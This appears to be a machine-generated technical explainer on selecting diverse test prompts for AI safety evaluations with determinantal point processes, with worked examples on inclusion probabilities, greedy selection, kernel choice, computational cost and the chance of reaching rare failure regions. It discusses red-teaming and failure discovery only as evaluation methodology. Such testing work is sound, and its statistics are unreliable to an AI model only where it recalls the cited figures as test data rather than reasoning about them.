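# Determinantal point processes for choosing diverse test prompts in AI safety evaluations, and whether they reach rare inputs

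## Choosing a few test prompts from many, and what "rare" means

Evaluators test the safety of an AI model by giving it inputs, called probe prompts, and checking whether it behaves unsafely, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon or encouraging a user who talks of suicide. They usually have many more candidate prompts than they can run. They write some by hand, generate others with a language model, and take the rest from published datasets or records of real conversations. The full collection of candidates is the pool, and the small set they choose to run is the suite.

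Evaluators can choose test prompts at random, by judgement or by rule. One rule, from probability theory, is the determinantal point process (DPP), which draws a random subset but favours prompts that differ from one another. Two hundred different prompts should reveal more about a model than two hundred near-copies of one prompt. But a diverse set may still miss the rare inputs on which the model fails dangerously, depending on what "rare" means.

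### Why suites are small

The test suite in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning in frontier models, contains 3,867 families of base prompts and 7,300 fixed attack variants, for a total of 11,167 cases. A suite this large is practical because the cases are text only and another language model grades the answers. Suites are smaller when people must do the grading or when each test takes hours.

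In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), automated graders scored more than 1,000 hard conversations in each of three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Comparisons by psychiatrists and psychologists covered only 507 to 677 items per area. These experts agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, so judging a single answer reliably may take more than one expert.

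Each test costs even more when the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 77 tasks with a limit of three hours each. On average, a task took 94 minutes and cost $48. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the 15, one pass through all 77 tasks cost about $30,581 at list prices. Many agent tests are cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

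Evaluators also pay these costs repeatedly, because any change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or surrounding software can alter its behaviour. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to reduce the costs by running only some of the tasks. Running 100 of the 500 software tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified cut the cost of testing one agent from $225 to $47.

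There is little published advice on how small a test suite can be. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, from August 2026, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex evaluations with several turns of conversation and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. According to Anthropic's announcement, its Safeguards team wrote this guidance to accompany a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. The two numbers are a rough guide for wellbeing evaluations, and the team doesn't claim they apply to other tests, such as those for help with biological weapons.

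### Prompts as points

To choose a diverse suite by rule, a computer needs a measure of how similar two prompts are. The usual measure is based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a language model trained for the purpose produces from the prompts' text. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and similar prompts lie close together. A common measure of similarity between two embeddings x and y is the cosine of the angle between them, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

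One selection method that Asgari and colleagues tested turns each task description into an embedding, compresses the embedding to ten numbers, and then repeatedly adds the task farthest from those already in the suite. The method doesn't require running the agent, which is a great advantage when runs are expensive, but it therefore selects prompts only by their wording and topic. Two prompts can be close together in the embedding space even if the agent answers one safely and the other dangerously.

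### Estimating an average and discovering failures

Evaluators use suites for two purposes, one of which is to estimate an average score, such as the share of prompts that a model handles safely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The score s on n independently drawn pass-or-fail prompts is an estimate of the population average, with standard error √(s(1 − s)/n). If a model passes 90% of 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 percentage points; with 1,000 prompts it is just under 1. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating standard errors and related statistics, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other are not statistically significant.

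At other times evaluators want to find failures so that developers can study and fix them. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, has traditionally served this purpose. One dangerous answer that others can reproduce shows that a failure exists, however unlikely it was to be found. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only relative to a stated distribution of harmful prompts and a stated criterion of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that failing to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the red team had little access or few resources.

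A suite that estimates the average well can be nearly useless for finding rare failures. Suppose two models behave alike except that one gives a catastrophic answer to one prompt in 10,000. Their true averages differ by 0.01 percentage points. The standard error of a 1,000-prompt suite at a 90% pass rate is about a hundred times larger, so an evaluator could measure both averages very well by ordinary standards and see no difference.

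Experiments by Asgari and colleagues, which compared fourteen selection strategies on ten agent benchmarks, show the reverse problem. No strategy was best at both estimating the success rate and finding failures. Category Partition, which sorts tasks into categories by features such as type, source and length and takes one from each category in turn, gave the most accurate estimates on five of the ten benchmarks at a budget of 20% of the tasks. For finding failures, it worked better to have a language model judge how hard each task looked and then pick the hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex failed 53.0% of the tasks chosen this way, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. The random figure is an unbiased estimate of the agent's true failure rate, so reading the 53.0% as an estimate would make the agent look about twice as unreliable as it is. Evaluators can correct such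 a figure by weighting the results if they know how likely each task was to be selected, but picking the hardest tasks by a fixed rule does not provide those probabilities.

These were common, ordinary failures at software work. The experiments show that the two purposes call for different selections, but they provide no evidence about failures that occur at a rate of one in thousands.

OpenAI handled the conflict by keeping its test results separate from figures for average traffic. Staff picked its test conversations about mental health because they were likely to draw a bad response, and the company warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

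### Three meanings of "rare"

A prompt is sparse if few other prompts in the pool lie near it in the embedding space. Sparseness depends on the pool and on the embedding model. If evaluators add fifty paraphrases of a sparse prompt to the pool, it stops being sparse, even though the model under test and its users haven't changed.

A kind of prompt can be infrequent, meaning that users seldom send it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thinking and about 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. It adds that such messages are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly. A popular chatbot has so many users that even an infrequent kind of message comes from many people.

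Finally, the failure region, meaning the set of inputs on which the model behaves unsafely, can be small. Its size is the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution falls inside it, so the same region can be small under one distribution and large under another.

The pool can differ considerably from real use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared the embeddings of prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with those of 9,089 real chatbot queries. The similarity was 0.19 among benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. In a pool built from such benchmarks, a harmful request has many close neighbours even though it resembles little of what ordinary users send. Kaur adds that the queries sample only ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be much closer to what real attackers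 write.

One type of prompt separates all three meanings of "rare". A user asks how to shield a bedroom from a neighbour's wireless router, and mentions halfway through that the router has been putting thoughts into their head. To be safe, an answer has to address the possible psychosis, because cheerful advice on shielding would confirm the delusion.

OpenAI estimates that such messages are infrequent in real use, but they need not lie in a sparse region of the embedding space. Nearly every word of this prompt is about home networking, so an embedding may well place it among many routine technical questions. If so, a selector that looks for isolated points would be no more likely to pick it than its harmless neighbours. In a later account of its work on self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI writes that signals of risk can be "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

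The size of the failure region depends on the model. On OpenAI's set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, automated graders found that 27% of answers from one version of GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines, compared with 92% from the next version. The failure region therefore shrank from 73% of these conversations to 8%, although neither the prompts' positions in the embedding space nor how often people in distress wrote had changed.

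### How far random sampling reaches

The natural baseline for judging a more sophisticated selector is independent random sampling, in which evaluators draw each prompt from the same distribution without regard to those already drawn. If a region has probability p under that distribution, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hit probability, the chance that the suite contains at least one prompt from the region, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

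With n = 200 and p = 1/100, the chance of missing the region is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%. With p = 1/10,000, it is 0.9999²⁰⁰, or 98.0%. In a pool of 10,000 prompts, a region of that size is a single prompt, and a random suite of 200 has a 1 in 50 chance of including it. The table gives the chance of a miss for other suite sizes, including the two in Anthropic's guidance and the 11,167 cases of *Thomson*, treating every case as an independent draw.

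| Independent draws | Chance of missing a region with p = 1/100 | Chance of missing a region with p = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.5% |
| 11,167 | practically 0 | 32.7% |

The number of draws n that gives a 95% chance of at least one hit satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, this is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. That makes 300 draws for p = 1/100 and 30,000 for p = 1/10,000. Kaur gives the exact figures as 299 and 29,956. Seven of the eight published suites in Kaur's audit have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100.

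By the same formula, if n independent draws produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A run of 200 prompts with no failures is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, which is 150 times one in 10,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators rely on this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

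The p in the formula depends on the distribution that evaluators draw from. If they draw from a pool of benchmark prompts, the result applies to that pool. Applying it to real users also requires an argument that their prompts resemble the pool.

A test suite can also reach a failure region without showing a failure, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no failures in a few answers may still fail occasionally. In the experiments of *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three answers, and a small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures. If the model fails on a fraction q of its answers to prompts in the region, and evaluators collect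 one answer per prompt, then pq replaces p. For p = 1/100 and q = 1/10, a suite of 200 prompts shows no failure 82% of the time, compared with 13% when the model always fails in the region.

Real suites violate the independence assumption most clearly, because people often write many prompts from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 200 prompts carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. As a rough approximation, the chance of missing a region with p = 1/100 then rises from 13% to 35%. Diverse selection aims to avoid this loss by keeping near-copies out of the suite.

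## How a determinantal point process picks a diverse set

The more alike two prompts are, the less often a DPP puts them in the same suite. A simpler way to keep out near-copies is to set a similarity limit and reject any prompt that exceeds it, but this treats a pair just under the limit the same as a pair with nothing in common.

*The coincidence approach to stochastic point processes* (Macchi, 1975) introduced determinantal point processes to describe fermions, a class of particles that includes electrons. No two fermions can occupy the same state, so they spread out as if they repelled one another. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) is the standard introduction for computer scientists. Its examples include choosing varied search results and summarising documents with sentences that don't repeat one another.

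### Similarity as volume

A DPP needs a table of similarities between every pair of prompts in the pool. This table is the kernel, L. It has one row and one column for each prompt, and the entry L_ij is the similarity between prompts i and j. For any subset Y of the pool, L_Y is the smaller table that remains after deleting the rows and columns of all other prompts. The DPP draws Y with a probability proportional to the determinant of that smaller table:

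P(Y) ∝ det(L_Y)

The determinant is a single number computed from a square table. For two prompts with similarity s to each other and 1 to themselves, it is 1 × 1 − s × s, or 1 − s². Two unrelated prompts (s = 0) have a determinant of 1. It falls to 0.75 at s = 0.5, 0.19 at s = 0.9 and about 0.02 at s = 0.99. Two identical prompts have a determinant of 0, so a DPP never draws both.

Geometrically, if each prompt's embedding is an arrow and the similarities are inner products of these arrows, det(L_Y) is the square of the volume that the arrows span. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles span a square with area 1, so the determinant is 1. If the cosine between them is 0.9 instead, they are 26 degrees apart and span a parallelogram with area 0.44, so the determinant is 0.19. Three arrows span a slanted box, and larger sets span its equivalent in more dimensions.

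Because volume is a property of the whole set, a DPP can detect redundancy that no single pair shows, such as when one item is a simple combination of two others. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017) point out in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* that methods based only on pairwise differences can miss such cases.

Suppose a pool contains a question about home networking, a question about hearing voices, and a third that mixes the two topics. If the first two embeddings are at right angles and the third lies exactly halfway between them, the mixed prompt has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others. No two prompts are near-copies, but the three embeddings lie in one plane, so the volume they span is zero and the DPP never draws all three. Real embeddings would rarely line up so exactly, so the determinant would usually be small instead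 of zero. But a model might handle both single-topic questions safely and fail on the mixed one, as in the earlier example of a user who believes a router is putting thoughts into their head.

### Choosing two prompts out of three

An ordinary DPP draws the size of the subset at random as well as its contents. Evaluators usually have a budget for a fixed number of prompts, so they need the version that Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, introduced. A k-DPP considers only subsets with exactly k members, and divides each determinant by the sum of the determinants of all such subsets:

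P(Y) = det(L_Y) / Σ det(L_Y′), where the sum runs over every subset Y′ of size k

For example, a suite might have room for two prompts from a pool of three. A and B are close paraphrases with similarity 0.9, and C has similarity 0.1 to both. The determinants of the three possible suites add up to 2.17.

| Suite | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | 8.8% |
| A and C | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 45.6% |
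| B and C | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 45.6% |

C is in two of the three suites, and the probabilities of those two suites add up to 91%. This is C's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the chosen suite. A and B each have an inclusion probability of 54%. If evaluators picked two of the three prompts uniformly at random, each prompt would have a 67% chance.

The three inclusion probabilities add up to 2 under either method because the suite always contains two prompts, so a DPP can only redistribute probability among the prompts. C gains 25 percentage points, and the other two lose about 12 each. The paraphrases can still appear together, in roughly one draw out of eleven.

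An ordinary DPP on the same kernel would often return a suite of the wrong size. It would draw no prompts 16% of the time, one prompt 47% of the time, two 34% and all three 3%. Kulesza and Taskar argue that adjusting the kernel to get the right size can distort which items are more likely to be picked, because an ordinary DPP uses the same numbers to control both the size and the contents of the subset.

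### Adding a quality score

Evaluators often have reasons to prefer some prompts to others. An earlier model may have failed on a prompt, or an expert may have marked it as important. A quality score q_i, which is a positive weight for each prompt, can express such preferences. The kernel then splits into quality and similarity:

L_ij = q_i S_ij q_j

Here S_ij is the similarity of the two prompts, with S_ii = 1. In the geometric picture, an arrow's direction represents what a prompt is about and its length represents the prompt's quality. A longer arrow spans more volume with any other arrow. The determinant for a subset is the determinant of its similarity matrix multiplied by the square of each member's quality score.

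If A has a quality score of 3 and the others keep a score of 1, every suite that contains A gets nine times its earlier weight. The determinants are now 1.71 for A and B, 8.91 for A and C, and 0.99 for B and C, for a total of 11.61.

| Prompt | Uniform choice | k-DPP, equal quality | k-DPP, A has quality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 54% | 91% |
| B | 67% | 54% | 23% |
| C | 67% | 91% | 85% |

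Raising A's quality score lowers B's chance of being selected far more than C's, because A is a close paraphrase of B and the two are unlikely to be selected together. This happens even though B itself hasn't changed. If the model fails on B but answers A safely, raising A's score has made the failure harder to find.

Since the formula squares the scores, moderate differences in quality can overwhelm differences in similarity. Chen and colleagues add a setting that controls the balance. Each item has a relevance score r_i, and a number θ between 0 and 1 sets how much relevance counts:

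log P(Y) = θ Σ r_i + (1 − θ) log det(S_Y) + constant

At θ = 0 only diversity affects the selection, and as θ approaches 1 relevance dominates. The rule is equivalent to giving each item a quality score of exp(αr_i), with α = θ / (2(1 − θ)). It was designed for recommending films and other products. For safety tests, r_i could be a rough prediction of how likely the model is to fail on the prompt.

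### The kernel of inclusion probabilities

A pool of n prompts has 2ⁿ subsets, far too many to list even when n is only a few hundred. A DPP is practical because the sum of all their determinants can be computed without listing the subsets. The sum equals det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the three-prompt example with equal quality, det(L + I) is 6.358, which matches the sum of the determinants of all eight subsets (counting 1 for the empty one).

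A second table gives the inclusion probabilities of an ordinary DPP directly:

K = L(L + I)⁻¹

The probability that the random subset contains every member of a group G is det(K_G). For a single prompt i, this is the diagonal entry K_ii. For two prompts i and j, it is K_ii K_jj − K_ij². The first term is the probability that both would appear if the process chose them independently. The second term can only lower this probability, so no pair is more likely to appear together than under independence.

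In the example, K gives A and B each a 37% chance of being included, and C a 50% chance. These probabilities add up to 1.24, the average size of the subset. Choosing items independently at these rates would put A and B in the same subset 13.9% of the time, but the DPP does so only 5.9% of the time.

These figures differ from the 54% and 91% of the k-DPP because an ordinary DPP often draws fewer than two prompts. Evaluators who fix the suite size can't take the inclusion probabilities directly from K, but they can calculate them from the eigenvectors of L, which exact sampling also needs. In very large pools, the inclusion probabilities of a k-DPP approach those of an ordinary DPP with a suitably scaled kernel.

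### Drawing a suite exactly

The k-DPP formula defines a probability for every suite but does not by itself provide a way to draw one. Kulesza and Taskar adapt a method that mathematicians had already developed for ordinary DPPs. It begins by finding the eigenvectors of L. An eigenvector is a list of weights, one for each prompt, that multiplication by L only scales, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. For a pool of n prompts, L has n eigenvectors, all at right angles to one another.

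In the three-prompt example with equal quality, the first eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 1.92 and puts equal weight on A and B, with a little on C, so it represents what the paraphrases have in common. The second, with an eigenvalue of 0.98, is almost entirely C. The third represents the difference between A and B, and its eigenvalue is only 0.10 because they differ so little.

The method then has four steps:

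1. Choose k of the eigenvectors at random. The probability of each group of k is proportional to the product of its eigenvalues.
2. Choose one prompt. Its probability is the average, across the eigenvectors in hand, of its squared weight.
3. Replace these eigenvectors with one fewer. The new ones span whatever part of the old space gives no weight to the prompt just chosen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no eigenvectors are left. Each round uses up one eigenvector and adds one prompt, so the suite has exactly k prompts.

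With k = 2, step 1 selects the first and second eigenvectors 86.6% of the time. Together they cover C and what A and B share, but not the difference between A and B. Step 2 then picks C half the time, and A or B a quarter of the time each. If it picks C first, the remaining eigenvector weights A and B equally, so each is equally likely to be the second pick. If it picks A or B first, the remaining eigenvector has all its weight on C, so the second pick is always C. With these two eigenvectors, the result is therefore always C and one of the paraphrases.

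The paraphrases, A and B, can appear together only if step 1 selects the third eigenvector. In 8.9% of draws, it selects the first and third eigenvectors, and the suite is then almost always A and B. In the remaining 4.5%, it selects the second and third, and the suite is nearly always C and one paraphrase. Combining the three cases gives a probability of 8.8% for A and B, the same as the determinant formula.

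Step 1 would be slow if a computer had to list every group of k eigenvectors. Kulesza and Taskar avoid this by going through the eigenvectors one at a time, from the last to the first. Let e_j(m) be the sum, over all groups of j among the first m eigenvalues, of the product of each group. If k places remain, the method accepts eigenvector m, whose eigenvalue is λ_m, with probability

λ_m × e_{k−1}(m − 1) / e_k(m)

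For the third eigenvector in the example, this is 0.10 × 2.90 / 2.17, or 13.4%. The 2.17 is also the sum of the determinants in the table of suites. In general, the determinants of all subsets of size k sum to e_k(n), which a computer can calculate quickly from smaller cases.

A prompt's inclusion probability under the k-DPP is the sum, over all eigenvectors, of the chance that step 1 selects the eigenvector times the square of that eigenvector's weight on the prompt. For prompt A, this gives 54%, as before.

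### Greedy selection

Evaluators might prefer the single most diverse suite, the subset of size k with the largest determinant, to a random draw that is only likely to be diverse. Gillenwater, Kulesza and Taskar (2012) note in *Near-Optimal MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* that drawing from a DPP is tractable, but finding its most likely subset is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. With a pool of 60,000 prompts, there are about 10⁵⁸⁰ suites of 200 to compare.

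Finding the k prompts with the largest determinant is NP-hard. Suppose each prompt stands for a person, and the similarity between two prompts is a small positive number if the two people know each other and zero if they are strangers. (Any positive number below 1/n gives a valid kernel for n people.) If k people are all strangers, their similarity table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 1. If any two of them know each other, the determinant is below 1. A method that always found the largest determinant would therefore also determine whether any crowd contains k mutual strangers, which is the independent set problem, a classic NP-hard problem.

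Sampling avoids the difficulty because it needs only the sum of the determinants, which can be computed from the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are not enough to identify the largest determinant.

The usual substitute is greedy DPP selection, which adds prompts one at a time, each time choosing the one that increases the determinant most. Chen and colleagues give an efficient version. For each prompt i not yet in the suite, it stores d_i², the factor by which adding that prompt would multiply the determinant. Geometrically, d_i is the distance from the tip of the prompt's arrow to the space spanned by the chosen arrows.

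At the start, d_i² is L_ii, the square of the prompt's quality score, and the first choice is the prompt with the highest score. After choosing a prompt j, the method computes for every remaining prompt

e_i = (L_ji − c_j · c_i) / d_j

and subtracts e_i² from d_i². The list c_i holds the values of e_i from earlier rounds, so that the method doesn't count the same overlap twice. It then chooses the prompt with the largest d_i² and repeats.

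In the example where A has a quality score of 3, d_i² starts at 9 for A and 1 for both B and C, so the method chooses A first. For B, e_i is 2.7/3 = 0.9, so its d_i² falls to 0.19. For C, e_i is 0.3/3 = 0.1, so its d_i² falls only to 0.99. The method then chooses C, and the determinant of the suite is 9 × 0.99 = 8.91, the highest of any suite of two.

Greedy selection can also miss the set with the largest determinant. Suppose the three prompts are about networking, hearing voices, and both at once, and the mixed prompt has a quality score of 1.1 while the others have 1. Greedy selection starts with the mixed prompt because its arrow is the longest. Each of the others overlaps with it by half, so adding either one gives a determinant of 1.21 × 0.5 = 0.605. The other two together have a determinant of 1, but greedy selection cannot drop its first choice.

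For some selection rules, the greedy result provably reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. One is facility location, which rewards a suite when every prompt in the pool has a close representative in it. The guarantee requires a score that never falls as the suite grows. It does not cover DPPs, because the logarithm of a determinant can fall as prompts are added, and never rises when quality scores are 1. Chen and colleagues describe the theoretical guarantees for greedy DPP selection as relatively weak, but say it is widely used because of its empirical performance. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) notes that researchers have often found greedy results to be near-optimal in practice.

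### Random draws and fixed sets

Papers and software often use the name "DPP" for both procedures, but they give evaluators different things. max-div's *DPPy*, a page comparing the Python library DPPy with other tools for choosing diverse subsets, leaves DPPy out of its ranking because the library samples and does not optimise. "Ask twice and you get two different subsets", it explains, and neither is supposed to be better. Greedy selection returns the same suite every time, apart from ties. (Evaluators can still reproduce a random draw by recording the seed of the random number generator.)

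When a suite is drawn at random, evaluators know each prompt's probability of inclusion and can use it to correct their estimates. Suppose the model fails only on prompt A, so the true failure rate in the pool is one in three. With a quality score of 3, A is in 91% of suites, and the model fails on one of the two prompts in each of those suites. Without correction, the average measured failure rate is 46%, well above the true rate.

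Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing each observed failure by the prompt's inclusion probability, then dividing the total by the pool size. A suite that contains A gives an estimate of 1 / (3 × 0.915), or 36%, and a suite without A gives 0. Over many draws, the average is exactly one in three.

The correction works poorly for prompts that the kernel makes unlikely to be selected. If the model fails only on B, the 23% of suites that contain B give an estimate of 143%, and the rest give 0. The average is again one in three, but no single suite gives an accurate estimate. Evaluators who want reliable averages as well as diverse suites should avoid quality scores that push some inclusion probabilities close to zero.

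Greedy selection gives every prompt an inclusion probability of either 1 or 0. In the example, it always chooses A and C, so evaluators never see a failure on B however often they repeat the procedure, and weighting the results can't correct for that. A k-DPP has a 23% chance of including B in each draw, so ten independently drawn suites would all miss it only 7% of the time. Ten suites also cost ten times as much to run as one, so this advantage matters most to evaluators who retest a model often and can draw a new suite each time.

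### Building the kernel

A table of similarities is a valid kernel only if no subset has a negative determinant, because no subset can have a negative probability. Mathematicians call a symmetric table with this property positive semidefinite. Suppose a human or a language model rates the similarity of three prompts, giving 0.9 for the first and second, 0.9 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third. Each rating looks reasonable, but the determinant of the full table is −0.62. Tables of inner products between embeddings are always positive semidefinite.

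Chen and colleagues describe a different weakness of cosine similarity. Two arrows that point in exactly opposite directions have a cosine of −1, so their determinant is 1 − (−1)² = 0, the same as for identical arrows. A DPP would therefore treat the most different pair possible as duplicates. They solve this by using (1 + cosine)/2, which runs from 0 to 1 and keeps the table positive semidefinite. This weakens the contrast, because two prompts at right angles now have a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, which lowers their determinant from 1 to 0.75.

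The length of the embedding also limits the size of the suite. Kulesza and Taskar note that a DPP's subset cannot be larger than the rank of L, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. With cosine similarity, the rank is at most the number of dimensions in the embedding. An embedding of 768 numbers therefore allows suites of up to 768 prompts, and every larger suite has a determinant of zero. Compressing the embeddings can make this limit severe. With a cosine kernel on the ten-number embeddings that Asgari and colleagues used, a DPP could not choose more than ten tasks.

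A Gaussian kernel removes the limit because it has full rank as long as no two embeddings are identical. It sets the similarity of two embeddings x and y to exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). Evaluators must choose the width σ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. If σ is much smaller than the typical distance between prompts, all similarities are close to 0, all determinants are close to 1, and the k-DPP picks prompts almost uniformly at random. If σ is very large, almost all similarities are close to 1, and the determinants become so small that rounding errors can be larger than they are.

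People also disagree about which items are alike. In their 2011 experiments on image search, Kulesza and Taskar showed paid workers five pictures and asked which of two further pictures was less similar to them. When one was an exact copy of a picture already shown, the workers chose correctly 80.8% of the time. Five people judged each of the real comparisons, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed, which was about half. They used these to learn a combination of k-DPPs from 55 candidate kernels based on features such as colour and texture. This combination matched human judgements significantly better than maximal marginal relevance, an older rule that adds items one at a time and penalises each for its similarity to those already chosen.

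The experiment supports learning a kernel from human judgements of variety. For safety testing, though, the ideal kernel would give two prompts a high similarity when the model is likely to fail on both or on neither, and people may not be able to judge this by reading the prompts.

### The cost for a pool of 60,000 prompts

A pool of 60,000 prompts is realistic. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) combined 35 benchmarks into a pool of 61,498 and chose suites of 70 to 200 prompts from it.

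The full kernel for 60,000 prompts has 3.6 billion entries and takes up about 29 gigabytes at standard precision. Finding its eigenvectors takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of prompts in the pool. According to max-div, exact sampling from a full kernel takes minutes for about 10,000 items, which is roughly the practical limit. A pool of 60,000 is six times as large and needs 6³ = 216 times as much computation, so sampling from it would take hours or days.

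With cosine similarity, evaluators can avoid building the full kernel. If each embedding has d numbers, the pool forms a table B with d rows and n columns, and L is BᵀB. The d-by-d table BBᵀ is much smaller and has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and evaluators can recover the eigenvectors of L from it. The amount of computation is then proportional to nd² + d³. The DPP selectors that Yao and colleagues tested also use the embeddings directly, whereas their facility location method builds a table of similarities and keeps only the largest entries to save memory.

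The table compares operation counts for n = 60,000, k = 200 and d = 768. They leave out constant factors, so they show orders of magnitude and not running times.

| Task | Cost grows with | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors of the full kernel | n³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Eigenvectors by way of the embeddings | nd² + d³ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| One random draw, once the eigenvectors are known | nk² | 2 × 10⁹ |
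| Greedy selection | nk² | 2 × 10⁹ |

Greedy selection also needs little memory, because it uses only the rows of L for the prompts it has chosen and can compute each row when needed. In laptop tests on pools of 2,000 to 6,000 items, Chen and colleagues' version ran about 100 times as fast as an older exact method and returned the same sets.

Exact sampling again takes a lot of computation with a Gaussian kernel, because no short table can replace it. One alternative is to start from any suite and make a long series of random swaps, accepting or rejecting each according to how it changes the determinant. After enough swaps, the suite behaves almost like a draw from the k-DPP. Calandriello, Dereziński and Valko (2020), in *Sampling from a k-DPP without looking at all items*, object that it is difficult to verify when there have been enough. *Efficient Sampling for k-Determinantal Point Processes*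 (2016) instead builds a small summary of the pool and samples from that. Both methods are approximate, so the inclusion probabilities are approximate too.

Calandriello and colleagues' method is exact and can leave most of the pool unread. It first takes a uniform random sample of the pool, which doesn't require reading the other prompts. It uses a small reference set to estimate each sampled prompt's inclusion probability, and keeps the prompt with a probability proportional to that estimate. It then accepts the kept prompts as a group or discards them all and starts again, with an acceptance probability that exactly offsets the errors from the uniform sample and the estimates. Finally, it draws a DPP sample from the accepted group. To get k prompts, it scales the kernel so that samples of size k are common, then repeats the procedure until it draws one.

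The fraction of the pool that the method reads depends on the kernel's effective dimension, which is the average size of the subset that an ordinary DPP would draw. The effective dimension roughly measures how many distinct items the pool contains. When no entry of L exceeds 1, the fraction read is at most k² divided by the effective dimension, where k is the number of prompts to choose. If the effective dimension is 700, choosing 10 prompts requires reading at most 100/700 of the pool, or about 14%.

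This guarantee is much less helpful for suites of the size that safety evaluators use. A suite of 200 makes k² equal to 40,000. In a pool of 60,000 with ones on the kernel's diagonal, the effective dimension cannot exceed 30,000, so the formula does not guarantee any saving. The bound on running time also has terms in k⁶·⁵ and k⁹·⁵, which put it far above n³ at k = 200. Calandriello and colleagues say that their analysis may be too conservative, and in their experiments the method was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. Even so, the method works better for choosing small suites from enormous pools than for choosing suites of several hundred.

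Evaluators could also thin the pool at random and run an ordinary k-DPP on what remains. Calandriello and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee a result even roughly like a k-DPP on the full pool. It is particularly risky in a search for rare failures. Thinning 60,000 prompts to 6,000 limits each prompt's chance of selection to at most 10%, no matter how unusual it is or how high its quality score.

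## Theory: when a DPP reaches sparse parts of a fixed pool

A suite finds a failure only if it contains at least one prompt on which the model fails. Let R be the set of such prompts in the pool. Evaluators don't know which prompts belong to R, but they can calculate how likely a DPP is to select at least one prompt from any given set and compare that probability with the one for random sampling.

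### The chance of hitting a region

It is easiest to begin with the chance that the suite misses R altogether. Start with 1 and subtract the inclusion probability of every prompt in R. This subtracts some suites twice, namely those that contain two prompts from R, so add back the probability of each pair, then subtract the triples, and so on. For an ordinary DPP, each of these probabilities is det(K_G) for some group G of prompts in R, where K is the kernel of inclusion probabilities. The alternating sum equals a single determinant:

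P(miss) = 1 − Σ K_ii + Σ det(K_{ij}) − … = det(I − K_R)

The last step uses the same identity that turned the sum over all subsets into det(L + I), with −K_R in place of L. The hit probability is therefore

P(hit) = 1 − det(I − K_R)

Lyons (2014), in *Determinantal Probability*, derives a more general formula, which gives the chance that a random subset contains all of one group and none of another. *Introduction to determinantal point processes from a quantum probability viewpoint* gives the formula for the chance of a miss in a form that also covers continuous space.

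In the earlier example with equal quality scores, A and B are close paraphrases, and an ordinary DPP includes each of them 37.2% of the time. If the model fails on both, R consists of A and B. The off-diagonal entry of K for this pair is 0.282, so the chance that the sample includes neither is 0.628² − 0.282², or 31.5%, and the chance that it includes at least one is 68.5%.

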